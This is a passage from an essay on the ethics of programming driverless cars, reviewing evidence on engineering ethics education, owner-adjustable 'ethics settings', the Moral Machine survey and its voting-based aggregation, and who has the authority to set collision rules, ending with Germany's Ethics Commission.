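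Newer and better evidence is more favourable. In *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong*, Noetel and Basarkod (2026) describe their review of 92 randomised trials with 12,693 students, from primary school to university, in 20 countries. In 54 of the trials, the control group had no ethics lessons. Students who had them were better at recognising ethical issues, gave better reasons for their judgements and were keener to prioritise doing the right thing. Four in five trials showed a meaningful benefit.

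The size of the effect comes from what seems to be an earlier version of the same review, *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues, 2024). It covered 66 trials with 9,978 students. In the 45 trials that compared ethics teaching with a control group, the average effect was 0.54 standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. An effect of that size, which is respectable for any kind of teaching, means that a randomly chosen taught student would score higher than a randomly chosen untaught one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the teaching did nothing.

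Noetel and Basarkod report that programmes built around discussion worked well, while lectures and readings alone did not. An eight-week series of lectures might therefore achieve very little, even if it satisfied an accreditor. Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues also note in *How Do We Know What Works?* that the benefits of ethics training vary considerably between programmes, so an average is a poor guide to any particular course.

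These trials included schoolchildren as well as undergraduates, and engineers may respond differently. *Do engineering students develop ethical reasoning capacities* (2019) reports that engineering students' moral reasoning improves significantly over their degree, but less than that of students in other subjects. It also reports that a carefully designed ethics course helps if it lasts more than four weeks. The moral reasoning scores come from a test in which people read a dilemma and rank the considerations that seem most important to them. The engineering students averaged 32.5 out of 100 on the P score, which is roughly the share of top rankings that go to moral principles instead of self-interest or existing rules.

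A higher P score means a student appeals to principles more often, which is not quite the same as judging better. McDowell's kind person might do badly on the test. Two engineers with high scores could still disagree about which of the three paths to take past a cyclist.

There is still little research on teaching the ethics of AI. *Ethics in AI for Higher Education* (2026), a systematic review, covers 25 studies published between 2021 and May 2025. Its starting point is that teachers and researchers remain unsure how to build ethical reasoning into courses that involve AI. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which engineers with and without ethics training design a cost function and independent judges compare the results. Such a trial would not be hard to run, since the exercise with the cyclist already produces a number.

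### Four years of engineering school

An ethics course is a small part of an engineering degree, and the rest of the degree may work against it. In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) followed 245 students who began engineering at MIT, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College in 2003. She asked them every year for four years what mattered for a successful career and what mattered to them personally. Some of the average answers follow.

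| Importance of | Scale | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1–5 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1–5 | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1–5 | 4.28 | 3.55 |
| Improving society | 1–4 | 3.32 | 3.24 |
| Helping others who are in need | 1–4 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

The later figures come from the third year for the first three rows and the fourth year for the other two. All five scores fell. The students' interest in how people use machines fell most, which is worrying in anyone who will design cars that drive among pedestrians. But their regard for professional and ethical responsibilities, the item closest to what an ethics course teaches, barely fell.

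Cech attributes the decline partly to the degrees. Students rated their programmes about 3.7 out of 4 for emphasis on mathematics and science, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for emphasis on ethical and social issues. Those who saw less emphasis on ethics, policy and broad education in their first year tended to lose more of their concern later. She calls this relationship causal, which seems too strong. Her statistical models explained only about 4% to 6% of the variation in how much students changed. Students also rated the emphasis themselves, and a student who cares little about public welfare may not notice when a lecturer talks about it. The study had no comparison group from other subjects, such as history or biology, so some of the decline may happen over four years of college whatever the subject.

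Her later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), also followed students at four colleges (326 of them, according to Glessmer, 2025). It found the decline again, and reports that interest in public welfare did not recover after college among those who took engineering jobs. So it seems unwise to rely on working life to make up for what the degree left out.

If Cech is even partly right, a single ethics course has to counteract what students learn in a few dozen others. Including ethics in the technical courses would at least change what those courses teach students to see as part of the job.

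### Codes of ethics and a class about meat

Professional bodies hope that a code of ethics will guide engineers after they graduate. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most taken from questions developers had posted online.

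The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected regulators' tests and cut their emissions only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to build software that evades a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

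The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real effect. The Volkswagen figures are compatible with the code reducing the share of willing developers by about 13 percentage points, or raising it by about 24. McNamara and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do when given two options. Still, it is sobering that four in ten experienced developers picked the test-evading software, whether or not they had just read a code of ethics.

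More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether the situations reminded them of anything in the news had been willing to write the software. All 12 students who were willing came from the other 44. This suggests that a story about what happened to a company and its victims may influence developers more than a list of principles does, and it would be easy to teach more stories. But students who follow the news may be more careful people anyway.

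The best evidence that an ethics class can change what people do comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes in California. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a video. The others did the same for an article on giving to charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among students who discussed meat, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards. Among those who discussed charity, it stayed at 52%.

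Two of the study's three authors, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, had found in earlier work that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, and he expected no detectable change. Their disagreement makes the result more credible. However, all the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, so the students may have followed their example rather than the argument.

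*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), by the same authors, repeated the experiment with teaching assistants who had a variety of diets. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among the 113 students whose receipts they could obtain, and stayed constant among 226 students from outside the classes. The paper also describes a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues with economics students, in which meat fell from about 58% of purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

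So a single hour of class can change behaviour, at least for some weeks. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat because it was a favourable topic. Philosophers who write about factory farming mostly agree that it is better to eat less of its meat, and students choose their own lunch and can act on the lesson again the next day. An engineer setting the weights in a cost function has none of these advantages. Philosophers disagree about the weights, and she chooses them with her team and managers, never meets the cyclist they affect, and may have taken the course fifteen years earlier.

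### When the employer sets the goal

One objection to the proposal is that engineers already know enough and lack only the power to act on it. According to McNamara and colleagues, for example, Volkswagen's software engineers objected to the test-evading software, but they took their objections to management and not to the authorities. The scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by 2017, and researchers estimate that the extra pollution led to 59 early deaths in the United States. The engineers had noticed the problem and reasoned correctly about it, so more ethics teaching would have added little.

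Schäfer's own example, Boeing, has the same difficulty. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, and he quotes a journalist's view that after a merger in the 1990s control of the company passed from engineers to executives who cared about the share price. He takes this as a reason to value technical expertise and the study of social effects equally, but it seems at least as good a reason to worry about who runs the company.

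The objection is weaker against a course that teaches people how to act. American engineering codes explicitly require an engineer whose judgement is overruled, at some danger to the public, to warn her employer of the consequences and notify the proper authority. Volkswagen's engineers gave the warning. A course could teach the second step, including whom to call and what protection the law gives. McNamara and colleagues add that a code can give employees a reason to refuse. An employee can more easily tell a manager that her profession forbids something than that she personally dislikes it, especially if everyone else on the team took the same course. Their experiment did not test this, because nobody in it had a real manager to refuse.

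Refusal and whistleblowing, though, mostly don't fit the trade-offs engineers make in driverless cars. The engineer who sets k to 4 breaks no law and deceives nobody. If she reported to a regulator that the car leaves cyclists a metre, the regulator might reasonably reply that a metre is allowed. Someone with the authority to set a standard for such trade-offs must do so before there is anything to report. Until then, an engineer who disagrees with her manager about k can do little except explain its effects in writing, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about them.

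### Who chooses the reading list

Another worry is that training will make engineers feel entitled to decide for everyone. A University of Delaware article about work by the university's own researchers cites Aditya Johri of George Mason University, who asks whether programming such actions should be the engineers' job at all and whether users should have more of a part in the design. A certificate in ethics might make those questions easier to dismiss. In a note to her paper, Cech rejects the technocracy of the 1920s, when some engineers hoped to run society, and says she wants engineers only to meet their existing obligations to public welfare.

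The meat study shows why the worry is serious, especially if the teaching is effective. In the group that discussed meat, 43% agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the other group. The assigned article argued for one side only, although the teaching assistants presented both. Students who change their minds about meat change what they themselves eat. But if a popular course for automotive engineers assigned an article in favour of minimising total harm, and moved opinion by the same 14 percentage points, an engineer it persuaded might move a million cars closer to cyclists, and neither the cyclists nor the passengers would have had any say in what the course assigned.

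Engineers without ethics training, however, also decide for everyone whenever they set a weight, and they may not realise it. Leaving them untrained would not return the choice to the public. A better precaution is to teach them where their authority ends, as the last part of the exercise with the cyclist tries to do. It is unknown whether courses succeed in this. The trials in the reviews measured moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character, and engineers could improve on all four while becoming more confident that they should be in charge.

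### What a short course can leave open

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to weigh the number of victims against a fair division of risk, and a three-credit course will not settle the question. If engineers needed the answer before they could build a car, the sixth step would fail. It would also fail for philosophers, whose verdicts change with the order in which they consider the cases.

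But a student can learn much that is undisputed, including what an ethicist could point out about the three paths past a cyclist. Teaching this would take a few weeks and would help engineers design a better cost function, whichever ethical theory is correct. *Towards a Psychologically Realist, Culturally Responsive Approach to Engineering Ethics* (2025) suggests drawing on moral and cultural psychology as well as philosophy, which seems sensible for engineers whose cars may drive in several countries. An engineer who knows that her intuitions about pedestrians come partly from the city where she grew up is less likely to treat them as requirements for the car.

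Such a course would not settle the contested weights. An engineer who had done well in it could tell her company that the choice between a metre and a metre and a half is a moral one, and describe who gains and who loses. She could also say that her training gives her no special right to make that choice, so the company would have to ask someone else.

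## Letting owners or the public supply the rule

An engineer who concludes that the choice is not hers can pass it to the car's owner or to the public. A company could give owners an *ethics setting*, an adjustable control that sets how the car weighs its occupants' safety against other people's. Or it could survey the public's moral preferences and turn the answers into a rule. Researchers have worked out both ideas in enough detail to show fairly precisely what a car would do.

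### The patient and the passenger

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, argues in an essay for The Conversation that the car's owner should decide how it responds. He regards the tunnel problem as an end-of-life decision, which medical ethics generally leaves to the person whose life it is. A doctor can recommend chemotherapy, but the patient decides whether to have it. In his view, designers who fix one response for every car wrongly treat the problem as having a right answer and take a deeply personal choice away from the person inside, which he calls "paternalism by design".

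The comparison fits only one of the owner's two options. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, and so does an owner who tells her car to swerve into the tunnel wall. But an owner who tells it to drive on risks the child's life, and hospitals don't let patients refuse treatment on behalf of strangers. The child never agreed to the setting and could not have known what it was. Millar's analogy therefore supports letting people sacrifice themselves, but gives little support to letting them protect themselves by endangering a stranger. He does say that users should exercise their autonomy only "where appropriate", but his proposal depends almost entirely on which cases count as appropriate.

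The person in the car may not own it. A robotaxi passenger would have to answer the question in the moments before the ride starts, while a cancer patient usually has time to think and a doctor to ask.

### A knob with three positions

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor describe in *The Ethical Knob* (2017) what such a control would do and who would be liable for the results. In its simplest form the knob has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save others, and in egoistic mode it always sacrifices others to save its passengers. In impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. If the passengers are in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

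Since a real car has only probabilities to work with, they also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the chance that the person will die, and takes the manoeuvre with the lower result. In their example x is 0.6, so the passenger values her own life at one and a half times a stranger's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the stranger:

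- swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the stranger's chance of dying were 70%, going straight would score only 0.28 and the car would drive at him, although a car set to be impartial would still swerve. With the original figures, the decision changes when x passes about 0.64, so a slight turn of the knob months earlier could determine which of the two is in danger.

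The formula is easy to compute, but the passenger sets only one of its weights. Someone else still has to decide how to count injuries, delay and comfort.

Their main argument for the knob is legal. A driver who saves her own life at the cost of someone else's may be able to plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in an office is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether he could use that defence. The knob returns the choice to someone whose own life is at stake. She might still have to pay damages, and her insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

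However, as Contissa and colleagues explain, the defence usually requires a present danger that the person could not otherwise avoid, and she was probably parked when she turned the knob. They reply that she had anticipated the danger, but this may hurt her case as much as help it, because a driver who had half a second to react is easier to excuse than one who decided in advance that a stranger should die in her place.

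### A prisoner's dilemma among owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners would be better off without the choice, because it would probably lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*. Here each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but if everyone acts selfishly, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose Ann and Ben each own a car, and each walks on streets where the other drives. Ann's car adds 3 units to her risk of death if she sets it to impartial and 1 if she sets it to egoistic. Ben's car adds 3 units to her risk if he sets it to impartial and 8 if he sets it to egoistic. Ben faces the same risks with the roles reversed. These figures are invented.

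| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses impartial** | Ann 6, Ben 6 | Ann 11, Ben 4 |
| **Ann chooses egoistic** | Ann 4, Ben 11 | Ann 9, Ben 9 |

Ann lowers her risk by 2 if she chooses the egoistic setting, whatever Ben does. Ben reasons the same way, so both end up with a risk of 9 when they could have had 6. If only one of them switches back to impartial, that person's risk rises from 9 to 11. A law that fixes every car at impartial would bring both down to 6. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a single mandatory setting is in people's own interest, even though it would sometimes sacrifice the owner.

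This depends on how people travel. If Ann drives nearly everywhere and is on foot near other people's cars only a fifth as often, her risk is 3.6 when everyone is impartial and 2.6 when everyone is egoistic. She then has no self-interested reason to want the law. A cyclist who owns no car would gain far more from the law, since her risk from each car would fall from 8 to 3, but she has no knob to turn, so she isn't a player in the game.

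The better argument for restricting owners is that egoistic settings put this cyclist at more risk without her agreement and give her nothing in return. She might not agree to a mandatory setting either, but she could at least vote for or against the people who impose it.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* presents the choice as a trilemma between personal settings, a mandatory setting and no setting, and defends the last. Having no setting would spare owners and legislators from ranking lives openly. But, as Himmelreich pointed out, a car must still do something when a collision is unavoidable.

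### Approving of a car and riding in it

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published surveys that found the same conflict in people's attitudes. As Contissa and colleagues summarise them, people were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths, even at the passenger's expense, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a regulation that would require cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people.

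One would expect the first two attitudes from Ann and Ben, since each does best when the other is impartial. But people also oppose regulation, which is the obvious solution.

If people acted on these preferences, making an impartial setting mandatory could increase deaths. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in some city. If every car were driverless, 12 people would die each year with cars that favour their passengers and 10 with impartial cars. If 80% of drivers would switch to cars that favour their passengers but only 60% to impartial ones, about 30 people would die each year in the first case and 46 in the second, because more people would keep driving themselves.

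But these were answers to hypothetical questions, from a time when few people had ridden in a driverless car. Waymo's passengers now ride without being told how the car weighs their safety against other people's. Perhaps they care more about price and waiting time, in which case a mandatory setting would deter fewer people than the surveys suggest.

### Forty million answers

Also in 2016, a team that included Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and Edmond Awad launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each session presented 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes, such as killing three elderly passengers or two children on a crossing. The characters came in 20 types, including pregnant women, doctors, criminals and dogs.

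Each session had thirteen dilemmas, which the site generated at random within limits. Twelve of them tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The thirteenth could contain any mixture of characters. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

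The site went viral, and *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) gives the total as 39.61 million answers from 233 countries and territories. Awad and his colleagues published the results in 2018. The preferences that stood out were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Most countries shared these preferences but differed in how strongly they held them, and the researchers grouped the countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contained most English-speaking countries and much of Christian Europe, the Eastern one most Islamic and Confucian countries, and the Southern one Latin America and former French colonies. In countries with a stronger rule of law, people more strongly preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally.

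The visitors were not a representative sample of any country, because they needed internet access and had to come across the site and want to play. A very large number of answers reduces random error but does not correct bias in who answers.

The design also forced people to choose. In a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat both sides equally. Hölzer reports that with this option, the share who wanted to save people of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and that results were similar for other personal characteristics. So if most people on a website choose to save an executive over a homeless person, it may only be because the site has no option for treating them equally.

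It is less clear what happened to the preference for saving more lives. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a 2025 book on these dilemmas, treat this preference as perhaps their most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray as showing that 81.6% of people still chose to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks the figures are reversed, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment while only 17.9% chose to save more people. If he is right, even the preference that seems most secure depends heavily on how the question is asked.

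A car also can't follow the instruction "treat them equally" without more detail. Suppose there are five people on one side and one on the other. The car could toss a coin, which would kill three people on average, or stay in its lane, which would kill whoever was there. The people who chose equality may not have agreed on which of these they meant.

### A voting procedure for a car

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers also helped to turn its data into a program. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the fact that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a machine could apply. They propose to use an approximation to what society thinks instead:

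1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.
2. Describe each outcome by 23 numbers, which record how many characters of each type would die, the total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
3. For each voter, find a list of weights β, one for each number, that best explains the voter's choices. The model assumes that the chance of choosing outcome X over outcome Z is Φ(β·(X − Z)). Here β·(X − Z) is the difference between the two outcomes' weighted scores, and Φ turns that difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%.
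4. Average everyone's weights to get a single list.
5. In an emergency, score each available outcome with the averaged weights and take the one with the highest score.

The models are averaged beforehand because a car has no time to consult a million of them in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove a theorem that simplifies the last step. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, but if the averaged model represents society's preferences, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

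The averaged model can still disagree with most of the voters. Suppose three people have these weights, which are negative because deaths are bad:

| Voter | A pedestrian's death | A passenger's death |
|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −2 |
| Second | −3 | −2 |
| Third | −1 | −6 |
| Average | −2.33 | −3.33 |

If either one pedestrian or one passenger must die, the first two voters would spare the pedestrian. The averaged weights favor sparing the passenger, because the third voter's preference is much stronger. The program infers how strongly voters feel from how consistently they choose, not from anything they report, and consistency is not obviously the same as strength of feeling.

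Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same outcome as an election among a sample of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% of the time with ten. But this compares the averaged model only with the individual models, so it doesn't test whether those models describe the voters. The real voters had made only about 14 choices each. In simulations, models based on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and those based on 100 choices did so 92.4% of the time.

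Noothigattu and colleagues would use the procedure only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter. They admit that letting sex and profession affect who lives is contentious, and the German Ethics Commission had already ruled it out. They also admit that the data don't include probabilities or degrees of harm, so the public's votes apply to the tunnel case but don't show how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

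The method may suit other decisions better. Some of the same researchers applied it to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. These voters knew the problem well, and the decisions would affect many of them directly.

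### What averaging does to a minority

Even a perfect survey would leave the question of how to combine the answers fairly. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine a population of two groups, where the members of each group agree with one another. They represent each group's weights as an arrow and use the angle between the arrows to measure how far the groups disagree. The groups agree on every case at 0°, on half at 90° and on none at 180°.

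If the minority is 30% of the population, it might seem fair for it to get its way in 30% of the disputed cases. When everyone answers honestly, averaging gives it about 26% if the arrows are 90° apart and only about 13% if they are 150° apart. The minority's share falls further below 30% the more the groups disagree.

People who understand the procedure can also exaggerate. If the minority pulls the average towards its own view, the majority can report a more extreme view than it really holds, so that the average is exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that if neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to exaggerate because they were playing a game on a website, but they would have more reason if their answers controlled real cars.

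Other ways of combining answers also have problems. If a program takes the median of each weight instead of the average, the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. If it picks one person at random and uses that person's weights, nobody has a reason to lie, and the minority gets its way in 30% of disputes on average. But it seems wrong to let chance decide whose morality will govern a fleet of cars. Real populations do not divide neatly into two groups, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even with more varied views.

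### Whether a poll can settle a moral question

The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to using the Moral Machine in this way. According to Rigley, he argues that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave first reactions instead of reasoning about what was right. In his words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He adds that people normally debate such questions rather than vote on them, and are entitled to go on disagreeing. Etienne also opposes driverless cars in general, partly because the money spent on them could relieve hunger instead. Rigley reasonably finds this argument weaker, since it would also count against many other products.

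LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using people's answers to moral dilemmas to test whether a program behaves ethically. If a program matched the majority in 98% of dilemmas, a company might advertise it as highly ethical, but the score would measure only its agreement with average opinion. He thinks such testing misuses the trolley problem, which philosophers never meant as a test with correct answers.

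LaCroix also says that moral dilemmas have no right answer "by design", which is as doubtful as Dodig Crnkovic's similar claim about the trolley problem. But his warning about the score doesn't depend on this claim, and it applies even to someone who believes there are no moral facts beyond what people accept. LaCroix concedes that a survey would be the right tool in that case, but researchers should still call what it measures social acceptability.

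One can defend polling without claiming that it finds the truth. An election gives a government authority to act even if the voters chose unwisely, and a vote about cars might likewise give authority to a rule. But unlike an election, the Moral Machine had no electoral roll or campaign, and its visitors were not told that their answers might guide real cars. The philosopher John Harris objected in 2020 that even genuine public agreement would not give anyone a moral licence to program cars to kill some people rather than others. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's argument about individual rights supports the same conclusion, since a majority cannot normally vote away one person's right to life.

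The Moral Machine's researchers reply that they never wanted to settle policy by referendum. They think experts should make the rules but should know the public's preferences, so that they can use them to break a tie or prepare to justify overriding them. Bonnefon has explained that the researchers included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy. They also accept that answers to all-or-nothing dilemmas do not show how people would divide small risks. In their example, one program kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, another kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists, and human drivers would have killed 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Nobody can tell from the public's views about the tunnel which program it would prefer.

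This is a good defence of the survey, but it doesn't cover the voting procedure, which uses the averaged answers to decide the case once the technical and legal options run out.

Later proposals give public opinion a smaller part. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues recommended a version of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In one of their examples, a program for allocating donated kidneys might first maximise the number of transplants, then use ordinary people's preferences to break ties. If those preferences favoured healthier patients, the researchers would check whether this disadvantaged poorer people and, if so, revise the rule.

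A carmaker could use the same method on the hypothetical fleet that passes between a truck and a cyclist. It could ask people to choose between the two lane positions that led to the same number of deaths, then check whether their choice put most of the risk on people who cannot afford a car.

Paulo and Kirchmair favour a similar method, in which policymakers combine public preferences with several moral theories. Hölzer welcomes this but thinks they pay too little attention to engineering. Like Koopman, he doubts that a car can recognise people's personal features, and he adds that current systems cannot always count the people in a group. Sensors also have more trouble detecting small people, so a car might put children at a disadvantage even if the public had voted to protect them.

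All these methods require someone to choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Adding an option for equal treatment reversed a large majority, so whoever writes the questionnaire has a good deal of power over the result. Someone with the authority to make these choices must do so before owners or the public can supply a rule.

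## Companies, expert commissions and governments as decision makers

A carmaker, a ministry or a panel of experts could write the questionnaire that the public answers, or decide how far owners may adjust their cars' ethical settings. But even if one of them knew the best setting, it might have no right to impose it on everyone else.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund examines an old argument for letting the wise rule:

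1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever people happen to think of them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. So those people should rule.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps but denies that the conclusion follows. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that a state that forces people to obey a law owes them a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, so even a real expert can't justify her power by pointing to her expertise.

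Suppose an ethicist correctly concludes that cars should leave cyclists 1.6 metres of space. A passenger who dislikes wide swerves has no way to check this, and may reasonably trust another ethicist, who recommends 1.2 metres, more. If a carmaker adopts 1.6 metres because the first ethicist said so, the rule is right, but the passenger has been given no reason to regard it as binding.

Estlund does not think that fairness alone makes a decision authoritative either. Tossing a coin to choose between 1.2 and 1.6 metres would be fair, but would give nobody much reason to respect the result. He compares democracy to a jury. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, because trials do better than chance, and nobody has to believe that the jurors are wiser than other citizens. A legislature might have authority over cars for a similar reason. Engineers and ethicists can improve its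 decisions by advising it, without making them themselves.

Experts settle many life-and-death questions without a vote, such as how thick a bridge's cables should be. In that case the engineer chooses only the means, because everyone wants the bridge to stand. People who share a road do not all want the same division of risk between cyclists and car occupants, so setting that division is more than a choice of means.

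Estlund's argument also does not obviously apply to companies. He writes about states, which give orders, whereas a carmaker gives the cyclist none. Human drivers decide every day how much room to leave her, and nobody asks what gives them the authority. Carmakers differ from these drivers mainly in scale. She meets many drivers with different habits, but a setting copied into a million cars works like a traffic rule that she had no vote on and can avoid only by staying off the roads. That seems close enough to governing to need some justification, though perhaps less than a state needs to imprison someone.

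The case for letting a company decide is that it knows its own system best, pays damages when the system fails, and can lose customers to competitors. But the cyclist is not a customer, and competition may well work against her if passengers prefer cars that arrive sooner.

### Politics among people who disagree

In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (2020), Himmelreich argues from such cases that people who share a road and disagree about morality need a way to settle on rules together, as well as a theory of what each of them ought to do. He wants designers to take reasonable disagreement seriously, leave people some control over their own lives, and ask whether those who make the rules have legitimate authority to do so.

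This political argument is persuasive but incomplete, because an engineer with a release deadline still has to enter a number. The company could use a provisional figure, publish it, and change it if a public body later chose another. But the argument does not settle what the provisional figure should be, and cars may drive with it for years.

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021), Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt offer a method for finding acceptable rules. Leben had taken maximin from John Rawls, but Brändle and Schmidt use Rawls's later work on how people with different worldviews can share a state. A free society will always contain reasonable people with incompatible religions and philosophies, so a rule that rests on only one of these views is not politically acceptable. Brändle and Schmidt propose starting from moral beliefs that people with different views share, which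 Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. Citizens then work these beliefs into a consistent set of rules through *public reason*, giving only reasons that others could accept without adopting the speaker's worldview.

"Each of us is more likely to survive under this rule" might be a public reason, but "Utilitarianism is true, so minimise deaths" is not, because a Catholic or a Kantian could reasonably reject it. The method also excludes path B past the cyclist, which puts both people at more risk than path C does. But it does not seem to decide between A and C, because harming fewer people and not putting most of the danger on cyclists are both reasons that anyone could accept. Rawls expected public reason to leave several reasonable answers in many cases, and thought citizens should then vote. So the method narrows the choice and explains why a vote on the remaining paths would be legitimate.

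Another difficulty is deciding who counts as reasonable. Someone whose view is judged unreasonable gets no veto, so whoever makes that judgment has a good deal of power. Nida-Rümelin, for example, thinks that benefits to others can never make up for violating one person's rights. If that view is one philosophy among many, it cannot decide the rule by itself, but if accepting it is a condition of being reasonable, several of the other views are excluded.

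Javier Rodríguez-Alcázar, Lilian Bermejo-Luque and Alberto Molina-Pérez propose a sharper break with ethics in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* (2021). They argue that how cars should react in emergencies is a political question, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a moral dilemma. On their view, political questions are about what serves a community's goals and can be answered without a moral theory. Legislators could then write a rule without first settling the trolley problem. However, if a town's main goal is fast traffic, a rule that endangers cyclists may serve it well. To object to that goal, the cyclists would have to say it is unfair to them, and it is hard to see how they could do so without appealing to morality.

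### Fourteen people in Berlin

In 2016 Germany's transport minister gave the question to a 14-member expert commission, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and several other members were professors of law or philosophy. The commission also included an auxiliary bishop, the president of the country's automobile club and the chairman of the national federation of consumer organisations. Two members came from carmakers: Renata Jungo Brüngger, a member of Daimler's board of management, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. No member came from an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians.

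The carmakers' executives could explain what was technically feasible, but their companies had a lot of money at stake. Still, the Commission's recommendations do not look like a list of what the industry wanted. The Commission wanted the state to monitor the cars and to license them only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It also wanted manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving cars they had already delivered. In Estlund's terms, the Commission's members had expertise but no authority, since they advised a minister who answered to a parliament.

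Their most disputed proposal is Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents. It prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also prohibits people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not.

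The members could not agree on why offsetting is wrong while reducing injuries may be right. They cited the Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. They also noted that a programmer, unlike the bystander at the switch, does not know who the victims will be. If a program lowers everybody's risk equally, even the people the car eventually hits had an interest in the program beforehand. But the Commission refused to conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

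Suppose a car's brakes fail and it is heading for three people crossing the road. The Commission thought it might be permissible for the car to steer so that it hits only one of the three, though its members disagreed. Rule 9 forbids the car to mount the pavement and kill a man standing there, even if that is the only way to spare all three. One person dies in either case, but the man on the pavement was in no danger until the car turned towards him.

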